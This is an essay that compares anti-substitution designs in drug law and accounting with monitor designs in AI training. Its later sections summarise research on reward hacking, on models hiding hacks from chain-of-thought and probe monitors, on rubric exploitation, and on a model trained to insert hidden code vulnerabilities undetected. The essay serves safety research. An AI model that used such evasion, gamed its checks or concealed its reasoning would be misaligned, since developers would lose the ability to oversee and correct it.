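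In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the criminologist John Braithwaite disputes a point conceded in both arguments, that rules are at least more certain. He agrees that rules give more certainty when conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake. But he argues that principles are more certain when conduct is complex and changing and the stakes are large, because a growing body of detailed rules gives well-advised people more gaps and contradictions to exploit. He favors binding principles illustrated by non-binding rules, and regular discussion between regulators and the people they regulate so that both come to understand the principles the same way.

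Part of his evidence comes from nursing homes. Australian inspectors who rated homes against 31 broad standards agreed with one another more than American inspectors did with hundreds of detailed rules. This is a good reply to the view that broad standards lead to arbitrary results. But agreement among trained inspectors doesn't guarantee that an outsider could have predicted their verdict, and being able to predict it matters more when the penalty is prison.

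### The case for deciding in advance

Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide for law students, illustrates the disagreement with two American judges and a railroad crossing. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it was clear enough that a careful driver should stop and look there that this could be made a rule. Benjamin Cardozo answered with situations where stopping to look would be unwise. Holmes could have replied that these were exceptions, and that drivers can predict a rule's effect much better than a jury's verdict.

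This kind of notice matters a great deal in criminal law. A shopkeeper can check a powder against a list of banned chemicals, but may not be able to tell whether a jury will consider it similar to cocaine. A list also promotes equal treatment of sellers, since different courts should agree on whether a given powder is banned.

Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, thinks writers often overstate the case for rules based on certainty and predictability. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991), he concentrates on how rules allocate power. Whoever writes a list of banned drugs decides what to ban, whereas a ban on "dangerous drugs" would leave much of that decision to police officers, prosecutors and juries. Ruth Gavison, replying in *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules* (1991), agrees that an important function of rules is to limit powers and divide responsibility.

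Schauer describes legal systems in which judges presume a limited set of rules to be binding but can override them. This is roughly how tax rules work in a country with a GAAR. The power to override is harder to accept in drug law, because a drug conviction can put someone in prison for years, while a GAAR mostly takes back money.

The four kinds of ban ask courts to decide different things:

| Kind of ban | Example | What the court has to decide |
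|---|---|---|
| List | Drugs named in Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 | Whether the product contains a listed chemical |
| Similarity clause | US Analogue Act, 1986 | Whether the chemical is "substantially similar" to a listed drug |
| Chemical class | US control of fentanyl-related substances, since 2018 | Whether the molecule differs from fentanyl only in specified ways |
| Ban by effect | Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 | Whether the substance can affect a person's mind |

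Lists and chemical classes are rules, and the similarity clause is a standard. A ban by effect is closer to a standard than to a rule, because nobody decides in advance which chemicals it covers, but whether a chemical has the banned effect is a factual question that laboratory tests can help answer.

### Lists and their successors

The stimulant mephedrone became popular in Britain as a "legal high", a drug that shops and websites could sell openly. Britain banned it and many related chemicals in April 2010. Sellers soon offered naphyrone, another stimulant, which fell just outside the ban's definition. The government banned naphyrone in July.

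In national surveys, mephedrone use fell by more than half over the next two years. But the surveys didn't cover the drug before the ban, so they can't show how much of the fall the ban caused. Many users also had other new drugs to turn to.

The same thing happened with synthetic cannabinoids, often called "spice", which act on the same brain receptors as cannabis. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), Britain was controlling a "third generation" of them by December 2016. Six months later it added another 29 drugs to its lists, including 12 related to the medicine methylphenidate and 16 sedatives called benzodiazepines. Countries across Europe reported 48 new drugs for the first time in 2011 and 101 in 2014.

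A list of banned drugs can still reduce harm. In April 2015, Britain temporarily banned a stimulant related to methylphenidate, and trading standards officers in Scotland then acted against the shops that sold new drugs. Researchers at an Edinburgh hospital found that admissions involving new drugs fell to a fairly low level before Britain began banning drugs by their effect. It probably mattered that the sellers were shops, because shopkeepers have more to lose than anonymous dealers and officials can visit again when the stock changes.

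American officials had the same problem with fentanyl, a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Chemists can modify it in many ways, and a few of the variants are even stronger. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) controlled these variants one at a time. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by Congress's auditors, notes that a federal researcher, a prosecutor and members of Congress compared this to "whack-a-mole". The attorneys general of every state complained that the system always lagged behind the manufacturers.

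Some federal officials defended the slower method. Before the DEA can permanently put a single drug in Schedule I, the most restrictive category, it needs evidence that people are likely to abuse the drug and that it has no accepted medical use. Officials are therefore less likely to ban a harmless or useful chemical by mistake. In terms of the earlier threshold condition, the list has a low rate of false flags, f, but its detection rate, p, is zero for a drug not yet on it.

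### Similarity in the American courts

Congress had tried to deal with unlisted drugs in 1986 by passing the Analogue Act, under which courts must treat a "controlled substance analogue" like a Schedule I drug if someone intends people to consume it. The definition covers substances whose chemical structure and effect on the nervous system are "substantially similar" to those of a drug in one of the two strictest schedules. It also covers a substance that the seller claims or intends to have such an effect.

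The Supreme Court considered this law in *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw). Stephen McFadden sold white powders known as "bath salts" to a Virginia video store for $15 a gram, and the owner resold them for $30 to $70. He gave the products names such as "Speed" and "The New Up" and told the owner they were like cocaine and crystal meth. But he often labeled them "not for human consumption" or stated that they contained no analogues of certain listed drugs.

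The labels used the language of the Analogue Act. They are an example of rewording, because the powder and its intended use were the same with or without them. They don't seem to have helped McFadden much, since the jury convicted him on all nine counts. A label that denies the presence of illegal analogues may even suggest that the seller knows about the Act.

McFadden argued that he didn't know the law covered his powders. The trial judge had told the jurors that they only needed to find that he knowingly distributed a substance with the relevant effect and meant people to consume it. The Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't enough. Prosecutors also have to prove one of two things:

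- that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even without knowing what the substance was; or
- that the seller knew which substance it was, or the features that made it an analogue, even without knowing its legal status.

The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference.

McFadden had also argued that the law would be unconstitutionally vague unless judges read it his way. The Court considered the law clear enough, and added that requiring knowledge reduces vagueness and limits prosecutors' discretion. That requirement protects innocent sellers, but it does less for someone who knows which chemical is in a packet and has to guess whether a jury will find it similar to a banned one.

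Chief Justice Roberts thought the second kind of proof was too generous to prosecutors, because knowing a drug's name doesn't always tell a person that the law controls it. He offered readers a quiz. Dextromethorphan and hydrocodone both suppress coughs, and people take both for pleasure, but which of them is a controlled substance? (It is hydrocodone.)

In a brief supporting McFadden in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued that federal appeals courts used markedly different tests of whether two chemical structures are similar, and that scientists had no agreed test either. The brief supports one side of the case, but prosecutors also dislike the law. The Justice Department has said that analogue cases take much more work than cases about listed drugs because they raise "complex chemical and scientific issues" (Congressional Research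 Service, 2024). Some synthetic drugs may fall outside the definition of an analogue because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several kinds of drug at once.

Kaplow associates this burden with standards. A prosecutor has to prove similarity in each case, even if another jury has already reached a verdict on the same chemical. The law had been in force for about 30 years when fentanyl variants began to multiply, so the threat of prosecution didn't stop substitution, though it may have discouraged some of it. But the DEA concluded that its existing approach did not do enough to prevent deaths and serious injuries from the new variants.

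### Controlling the whole fentanyl family

In February 2018, the DEA temporarily put a class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The class covers molecules that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, unless another part of the law already controls them. Thousands of chemicals fit this description, including many that nobody has ever made. A chemist can check whether a molecule belongs to the class without testing its effects, so the rule is as clear as a list of named drugs but covers far more chemicals.

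Congress repeatedly extended the order and made the class permanent in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the government may publish a list of chemicals in the class, but a chemical that meets the definition is illegal even if it is not on the list. Braithwaite proposed a similar arrangement for principles, in which examples illustrate the law but do not limit it.

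The class-wide order seems to have reduced the substitution it was meant to stop. GAO found a decline in encounters with fentanyl variants that the DEA hadn't listed individually, based on law enforcement data from 2016 to 2019. Law enforcement officials told GAO that the order had reduced the incentive to invent new variants. GAO didn't determine the cause of the decline, and China, a main source of these drugs, introduced its own class-wide ban in May 2019.

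Prosecutors hardly used the new power at first. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports two federal cases involving the class in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, though several more were awaiting sentencing. The ban may have deterred people, laboratories may have seldom found the drugs, or prosecutors may have preferred other charges. Kaplow's cost test leaves out what a rule prevents, and by that test a rule with three cases in two years looks expensive.

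The class-wide ban didn't bring down deaths from fentanyl. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), a member of Congress noted that fentanyl-related overdose deaths had kept rising despite the ban, while deaths from other drugs had fallen. Federal fentanyl cases rose from 895 in 2019 to 3,639 in 2024. Ordinary fentanyl was already illegal without a prescription, so the ban gave the authorities no new power over it.

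Traffickers may have gone back to fentanyl itself, which the law had banned first. New variants were attractive partly because they were harder to prosecute, so once they carried the same legal risk as fentanyl, traffickers had less reason to pay chemists to develop them. If that is what happened, closing the legal gap stopped one substitution without ending the trade.

The class also includes chemicals that do no harm. Critics say that it covers inactive molecules, and researchers gave GAO the example of naloxone, which resembles a controlled drug but reverses opioid overdoses. More than 100 civil rights groups objected in 2021 that the class exposed more people to mandatory minimum sentences.

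The evidence on how the ban affected research is mixed. The DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class, typically within about two months of receiving a complete application. But some told GAO that getting every approval they needed could take more than a year, and others may never have applied. The 2025 law simplified registration for many researchers, but it didn't include a faster way to remove a chemical from Schedule I if it turned out to be harmless, which several other bills had proposed.

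### Banning drugs by their effect

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act took effect on May 26, 2016. It prohibits making, importing and supplying any substance meant for human consumption that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under older law. Having a psychoactive substance for personal use is an offense only in prison or other custody.

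The government said one of its aims was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which a slightly different drug followed each ban. Under the new law, changing the molecule doesn't exempt a product if it still gets people high.

Defendants tried three arguments in court:

- Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is a medicine and therefore exempt. The Court of Appeal held that canisters which nobody had made for medical use, and which people were supplying only for pleasure, weren't medicines.
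- Nitrous oxide isn't psychoactive. The Court of Appeal held that it is.
- Laboratory tests can't prove that synthetic cannabinoids are psychoactive. Several Crown Courts accepted the evidence.

By the time of the Home Office's review, the courts had accepted none of these arguments. The government hadn't needed to amend the exemptions, and officials knew of no legitimate trade that the law had harmed. This supports Braithwaite's claim that a broad norm can be fairly certain. The American similarity clause, also a standard, produced much less agreement. One likely reason is that whether a substance can affect someone's mind is a more definite question than whether two molecules are substantially similar.

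The law gives the police broad powers, which worries defenders of rules, but officers used some of these powers sparingly at first. They recorded only 69 stops and searches under the law in the United Kingdom up to the end of 2017. They relied more on arrests, making 492 in the first six months across England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Open sales nearly disappeared. Six months after the law took effect, police forces had identified 332 shops that no longer sold the drugs and another 31 that had closed. Of 104 British websites selling the drugs, 85 closed, stopped selling them or said they had moved elsewhere in Europe when the law came into force. Only three of the rest were still active in August 2017. Much of this was voluntary. One officer said 14 of the 24 shops in his area had closed before police could deliver a warning letter.

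Users and support workers in Manchester reported that street dealers were selling synthetic cannabinoids almost immediately after shops stopped selling them, often near those same shops. In the north-east of England, some shops kept selling stock they had bought before the ban, but less openly. Selling the same drug out of sight is closer to omission than to plan substitution.

The Home Office's figures on use and harm point in different directions:

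| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who had used a new drug in the past year, England and Wales | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| The same, ages 16 to 24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Adults who had used any other illegal drug | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| Calls to the national poisons service about new drugs | 464 | 143 |
| Adults in treatment for new drugs in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 | 4,816 |
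| Deaths involving new drugs, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths involving new drugs, Scotland | 125 | 304 |

About 100,000 fewer people reported using new drugs in the first survey after the ban. The fall came entirely from people who also used other illegal drugs. The share of them using new drugs dropped from 7.7% to 4.2%, while the share among everyone else stayed at 0.1%. The Home Office concluded that higher prices and lower availability were the more likely reasons for the fall, not the law's disapproval. One Scottish charity reported that the price of synthetic cannabinoids had risen from £7 to £12 a gram over three years.

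Since overall drug use didn't fall, some of these people may have gone back to cannabis or cocaine. In one survey, young people said they had, because new drugs were no longer cheaper or easier to get. The Home Office couldn't measure how common this was, because no survey followed the same users over time.

Some of the improvement also started too early for the law to explain it. Calls to the poisons service had already fallen from 669 to 464 in the year before the law took effect, as local officials closed shops. And without the law, the government would have continued to add drugs to its lists, so a before-and-after comparison tests a ban by effect against a growing list of banned drugs, not against no ban.

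Nitrous oxide use barely changed. In 2013/14, 2.3% of adults had used it, compared with 2.4% and 2.3% in the two surveys after the ban. Synthetic cannabinoids remained common in prisons, where possession was now an offense, and inspectors continued to link drug use to violence and debt.

The increase in Scottish deaths came mostly from etizolam, a benzodiazepine that often appeared with heroin or methadone. Deaths involving it rose from 100 to 259 in the first year. The ban on supplying psychoactive substances already covered etizolam. In December 2016, the government's advisers recommended adding it to the temporary list, but the minister refused because temporary listing would have made it legal to possess in prison. The government listed it permanently in June 2017.

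The Home Office judged that the law had not stopped producers from introducing new drugs to replace banned ones. Testing in Britain found eight previously unseen drugs in 2016/17, the same number as the year before, although these counts are small and the sources of the samples changed. A Welsh testing service found 73 new drugs in its samples in the year after the ban, compared with 128 in the year before it. Across Europe, newly reported drugs fell from 98 in 2015 to 51 in 2017, which the European monitoring agency attributed partly to national bans and to controls in China.

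Chemists still had two reasons to change a molecule. Drug markets are international, so a new drug that is illegal to sell in Britain may still be legal elsewhere. The penalties for supplying new drugs were also lighter than those for listed ones. In England and Wales in 2017, the average prison sentence for supplying a psychoactive substance was eight months. For making or supplying listed drugs, it ranged from 15 months in the least serious class to 45 in the most serious.

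### Nitazenes and the problem of attribution

Nitazenes are synthetic opioids that chemists first developed in the 1950s. They act on the same brain receptor as heroin and fentanyl, and some are stronger than fentanyl. But they have a different chemical structure, so the American ban on fentanyl's chemical relatives doesn't cover them. They began to spread in illegal markets around 2019, soon after that ban and a similar one in China, and deaths from them have since risen in several countries, including Britain.

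The timing makes nitazenes look like the next substitute. Critics of the class-wide fentanyl ban had warned that its definition left out dangerous opioids with other structures. A bill introduced in Congress in 2019 would have avoided this gap by controlling opioids according to the receptor they act on, combining a chemical test with a ban by effect.

British experience complicates that explanation. The ban by effect already covered nitazenes when they arrived, so nobody could sell them legally by pointing to their structure. Suppliers may have chosen them for reasons that have little to do with bans on new drugs. Very potent drugs are easy to smuggle because a small packet contains many doses. The Taliban's ban on growing opium poppies in Afghanistan, announced in 2022, may also have encouraged European dealers to look for drugs to replace or strengthen heroin. Laboratories also find more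 of a drug once they start testing for it.

To attribute nitazenes to the fentanyl ban, researchers would need evidence from suppliers, such as advertisements showing that the same producers offered fentanyl variants before the ban and nitazenes after it. National death counts can't show this. Some new mixtures also aren't replacements for a banned variant. GAO has described overdose deaths from fentanyl combined with veterinary tranquilizers such as xylazine, which dealers add to fentanyl.

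### What people do under precise and vague norms

Comparisons between countries can't separate the effect of a drug law's wording from the effects of its penalties, policing and the local market. Accounting researchers have isolated the effect of wording by giving professionals the same case under different norms.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked experienced financial managers whether to classify a lease in a way that put debt on the company's balance sheet or in a way that kept it off. Managers who had a precise standard with numerical thresholds were more likely to keep the debt off than those who had a less precise standard. A manager with a threshold can point out that the lease falls below it, while managers without one had to consider whether someone might later challenge their judgment.

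Vague wording can also leave room for self-serving judgments. In *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (1995), Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson tested tax practitioners who had a reason to please a client. When the standard described the required chance of success in words, the practitioners read those words loosely enough to support what the client wanted. When a numerical probability made the standard more precise, they judged the evidence more favorably instead, and their advice remained about as aggressive. This change in justification is closer to rewording than to plan substitution.

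For *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at a large accounting firm about their clients' attempts to manipulate reported profits, and collected 515 examples. Managers tended to design transactions around the standards when these were precise, and to rely on convenient judgments and estimates when they were vague. The auditors were less likely to correct manipulation that suited the standard in this way. They could describe only the attempts they had noticed, so the survey probably misses the most successful ones.

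## Which monitor designs resist substitution

A monitor resists substitution if it flags the best cheat still open to the model much more often than it flags honest work. Catching the original cheat isn't enough, and a larger penalty helps only when there is a gap between the two flag rates. The table compares six designs on this basis.

| Design | What it catches | Substitute it leaves open | Cost in false flags |
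|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Listed strings, every time | Any unlisted wording, or silence | Low for exact strings, higher for word families |
| Itemized rubric | Failures on the listed items | Answers that satisfy the items and are worse in other ways | Depends on the judge that applies it |
| Judge asked about purpose | Openly described cheats, including new ones | Cheats that look honest in whatever the judge reads | Often high, up to about half of honest work |
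| Check of outcomes | Cheats that produce a wrong result | Anything the check doesn't measure | Low, though honest mistakes can look like cheating |
| Several different monitors | Cheats that at least one of them catches | Blind spots they share | Adds up across the monitors |
| Monitor kept out of training | Some of the cheats that training left behind | All of them during training, because it affects no rewards | Good models that the developer discards |

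The evidence on word lists and judges of reasoning is mostly about rewording and omission, while the evidence on rubrics and outcome checks is about what models submit.

### Word lists and rubrics

Word lists do worst. A list of about seventy strings still left Skaf and colleagues' small model a way to write "times".

A rubric is a more sophisticated list, with criteria written for a particular prompt. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

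*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a rubric adds up its criteria, a model can make up for missing a critical one by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for telling a patient to go to the hospital and 1 point each for seven minor items. An answer that covers all seven minor items but doesn't mention the hospital scores 7 out of 10, while an answer that sends the patient to the hospital and covers three minor items scores 6. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if the model meets every criterion in the group.

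In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how models exploit the judge that applies a rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, three stronger models rechecked the credits the model had newly earned.

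| Judge and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Criteria wrongly denied before training | New credits that all three checkers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

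Wrongly denying credit is the equivalent of a false flag here. The strong judge made fewer errors both in denying credit and in granting it, so it wasn't simply stricter.

The most common error, about a third of 53,447 cases, was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The mix of errors hardly changed during training, and the models used the same kinds of tricks more often.

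Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward bad answers. The three checkers compared the original model with the one trained under the strong judge on the medical questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

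Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. An expert can list the facts that a good answer should include, but not all the ways an answer can mislead. Britain's list of taxable bonus assets had the same weakness.

These models had no forbidden plan to abandon, so the experiment shows what gaps in a rubric lead to, but it doesn't measure how often a penalized model switches plans.

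### What a judge of purpose can see

A monitor that assesses whether the model is genuinely trying to solve the problem doesn't rely on a list of prohibited behaviors, so the model can't evade it just by switching to an unlisted one. But the mathematics monitor described earlier applied roughly this test, and the model still hacked 97% of the time. That monitor checked only the reasoning, so it missed the cheating in the answers.

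*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes a comment in which Josh Levy made a similar point about OpenAI's 2025 experiments. OpenAI's monitor saw the agent's reasoning but not its code edits or other actions, because the researchers wanted to study pressure on the reasoning alone, so the agent only had to stop describing the hack. Levy thinks that if the monitor had seen everything, solving the problem might have been easier than hiding the hack in both its reasoning and its actions.

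Letting a monitor see the model's actions helps, but it isn't enough. Wong and colleagues' judges read the submitted code, and the models still learned to make their hacks look legitimate. This is closer to rewording than to a change of plan.

Detectors that read a model's internal activations can also be fooled. Cundy and Gleave found that their lie detector responded largely to whether an answer was true, even on unfamiliar material. But it also relied partly on accidental features of the text, so a sensible answer written by hand could fool it.

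### Checks of outcomes

An outcome check doesn't depend on how the model describes its work. When the real tests determined the penalty in the run_tests() experiments, hacking fell to about zero and the models solved more problems. No other design has such strong evidence that models abandoned the penalized behavior.

Outcome checks work only if someone can measure the outcome, and a developer who can do that easily could correct the task reward instead. They are therefore most useful as monitors when they are too slow or expensive to run on every attempt.

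Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't fully protect the reasoning, either. Korbak and colleagues warned about spillover from answers to reasoning, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies a second route. Because each piece of text depends on what came before, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The study concerns rewording and omission and proposes a mitigation for each route.

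### Several monitors together

Two monitors that each miss 10% of cheats will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent. If they miss the same cheats, the second adds nothing. If each wrongly flags 5% of honest work, together they can wrongly flag up to 10%.

Monitors are hard to keep independent, because training moves the model toward whatever they miss. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, three judges had no influence on the reward, yet their accuracy fell by most of the amount that the penalizing judge's did. Monitors that read different things should make fewer of the same errors.

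*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden vulnerabilities into code without getting caught. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler vulnerabilities, which is a change of plan. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to argue that the vulnerability was harmless, which is closer to rewording. When both monitors were used together, the model couldn't use its reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

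This result is encouraging but limited. Anthropic rewarded the sabotage itself, so the experiment tested how hard it was to evade both monitors, not whether a model would choose honest work instead. Sonnet 3.7 is also an old model, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra have more control over what they write.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of research on training with detectors, describes a combination that improved behavior. Prasad and colleagues used probes to find false claims in a model's answers and to score its corrections. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's activations couldn't hide false claims from them. They also multiplied the reward by another model's ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic. The trained model, running together with the probes,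 made 58% fewer false claims, and the probes still worked on it afterward. An honest alternative was easy to find because the model could answer "I don't know."

### Monitors kept out of training

A monitor that has no effect on the reward gives the model no incentive to evade it. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argues that checking a finished model with a detector is therefore very different from training against the detector.

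In his example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also summarizes, 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, meaning models with aims the developer didn't intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. If the developer penalizes failure during training, the training makes that change. Passing is then almost no evidence of alignment, so the chance that a model that passes is aligned stays at about 10%.

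Suppose the developer instead trains without the test and discards every model that fails. Bayes' rule gives

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned) = (1/9) × (0.9/0.1) = 1.

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance. The test is the same in both cases, but it stays useful only if training hasn't taught models to pass it.

The method is expensive, since only 18% of models pass and the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, uses a hypothetical cost of $10 billion per run. It also argues that training on a test can produce more aligned models, which may matter more than keeping the test informative. In its example, if training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off doing so even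 if every misaligned model passed. According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, before a model can fake the result.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a developer's second run will probably resemble the first, so a failure should lower the estimated chance that the next one passes. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until a model passes is also slowly optimizing against the test.

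Held-out checks have worked in several experiments. In Zhou and Tao's runs, hidden tests exposed the cheating even when the monitor gave the same low readings for honest and dishonest models. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* trained open models until their reasoning fooled a monitor, and probes on their internal activations still detected most of the hacks. That study concerns concealment, because the models kept cheating while their reasoning looked innocent.

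A monitor can lose accuracy even if it never affects the reward. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on programming tasks where hard-coding the visible test case earned the most reward. According to the review of research on detectors, probes for general deception separated hard-coded from honest solutions almost perfectly before training. Afterward, they ranged from slightly better than chance to worse than chance, even when no probe had influenced the reward. The models had also become more likely to describe hard-coding as acceptable.

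A new probe trained on examples of hard-coding still identified it perfectly. The information remained, but finding it required knowing what to look for. A developer should therefore retest a held-out monitor on known cheats before trusting it.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the studies of the run_tests() environment, worries about developers penalizing a model with a probe that they retrain every hundred steps or so. Constant retraining may catch more cheating in the short term, but it could teach the model to represent cheating in ways that no similar probe can detect. If the penalizing probe stays fixed, he expects that a new probe will probably work on the model after training.

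### Where the comparison with law breaks down

General anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) and bans defined by effect suggest that a broad standard should resist substitution better than a list. Three differences between courts and model training weaken that conclusion for AI. This argument is an inference from the cases above, not a finding from either field.

One difference is that a monitor makes far more decisions than a tax panel. The GAAR Advisory Panel published four opinions by the end of 2017, while a monitor in one of Wong and colleagues' 200-step runs gave about 51,000 verdicts, each of which affected the model. Broad tax principles turned into fixed rules as planners studied a handful of judgments. The same can happen to a fixed judge within hours, however broad its instructions are, because the model learns what the judge actually accepts.

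Models also differ from taxpayers in how they respond to risk. A certain penalty of 1 and a 10% chance of a penalty of 10 have the same average, but a cautious taxpayer would fear the second much more and might stay well away from a vague boundary. Training that maximizes average reward gives the two penalties equal weight. Uncertainty about the judge makes learning noisier, but it deters the model only if it raises the average penalty.

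Finally, a court can rule against conduct years after it happened. The UBS decision came 12 years after the bonuses, and the possibility of such a ruling gives taxpayers a reason to avoid similar schemes. In ordinary training, a model that cheats undetected gets its reward immediately and keeps it.

#### Changing the judge

A developer could try to make the judge less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, because GRPO's comparisons would otherwise be meaningless. They tracked the real quality of the answers with a stronger judge, made by another company and not used in training.

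Dropping criteria from the rubric slowed the decline in the stronger judge's score but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked near step 200. By step 600 it had fallen 21.5 points with the full rubric, 18.0 with about 30% of the criteria missing, and 16.4 with about half missing. On medical questions, the gain in the later part of training was only 1 to 2 points.

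Yang and colleagues show mathematically that randomly removing criteria from the rubric changes the scale of the average training update but not its direction. The model faces a different rubric at each step, but the average of those rubrics is still the original one. The removal mainly adds noise to updates that depend on a single criterion.

Alternating between judges has a similar limit. Suppose a cheat always gets past judge A, while judge B catches it 90% of the time. If each attempt goes to one of them at random, the detection rate is 45%. In the earlier invented example, honest work was the better strategy only when detection exceeded 55%, so the model would still do better by cheating. Judge B helps because it catches cheats that judge A misses, not because the model can't predict which judge it will face. Sending every attempt to both judges raises detection to 90%, but also produces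 more false flags.

#### Reviewing old attempts

A developer can keep training transcripts and search them again when a better monitor becomes available. The prospect of a later search won't deter a model from cheating during training, unless the model somehow anticipates it. The search helps because the developer can act on the results, for example by going back to a copy of the model saved before the cheat spread.

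Training on cleaned transcripts is less reliable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the detected hacks from one model's transcripts and trained another model on the rest, but the second model still learned to hack.

#### Larger penalties for abuse

Canada and Britain both added penalties to their GAARs, and heavier penalties also worked better in several of the AI experiments.

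The common version of GRPO limits the effect of raising a penalty, because it divides each answer's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a monitor flags one answer out of 16 and the other 15 score equally. The flagged answer is just under four standard deviations below average whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. A penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the reward gained by cheating, but increases beyond that have less and less effect.

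Very large penalties also make false flags more damaging. Wong and colleagues report that 12 of their 670 training runs collapsed to almost no reward, some of them under monitor penalties. In the collapse they examined, nearly all of the monitor's flags were false alarms. They think penalties that rise with the monitor's score encourage this, because such penalties take at least a little reward from most answers and so constantly push the model to change how it looks to the monitor.

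### Whether to penalize reasoning at all

Some researchers think developers should never train on a tool they use to understand a model. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes a model's thoughts more aligned and partly makes the unaligned ones harder to detect. Steven Byrnes quotes this in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees that the danger is serious.

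In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule on his blog thezvi: developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to inspect that method. He calls breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique". Developers have few ways to find out what a model is doing, and he thinks breaking the rule would take those away just when developers need them.

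Nanda replies that all training uses proxies for good behavior, such as human ratings of answers, which a model can learn to exploit. He sees no fundamental reason why training on outputs should be acceptable and training on internal activations forbidden. Which proxies fail, and how badly, is an empirical question. He also thinks internal activations might reveal what outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

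The researcher Bronson Schoen answered that the important difference is whether another detector remains. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on reasoning can still check the activations. If training on activations removes the signs of bad behavior there, there may be nothing left to inspect. Schoen also worries about the burden of proof, because he expects companies to use any helpful method until someone shows that it causes concealment. Nanda thinks other researchers could show that fairly easily. He also thinks "activations" covers many tools, which may not all fail together.

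John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, takes the objection further and opposes even ordinary training on human ratings, because it rewards bad behavior that looks good. He proposes instead to understand models well enough to write the intended goal into them directly. Nobody can do that yet, so for now developers can use his position mostly to decide what not to trust.

#### Evidence on the dispute

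*The Obfuscation Atlas* supports Nanda's view that the answer depends on conditions. When the penalties from a probe and for drifting from the original model were both strong enough, training produced honest models, which passed all the tests as often as models that had never had a reason to cheat. With weaker penalties, some models learned to justify hard-coding as good engineering, and others admitted the hack but put the hack in the part of the answer that earned the reward.

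According to the review, probes may be safer than they sound, partly because of how the reward works. It determines how strongly training reinforces an attempt, but doesn't indicate how to change the activations to satisfy the probe. Any evasion therefore has to start from chance differences between the model's attempts. Another experiment discussed in the review rewarded models for harmful text that a probe missed, so they could earn the reward only by evading the probe. About 30% of the evasion remained when the researchers made the original and trained models process identical text, so the activations themselves had changed.

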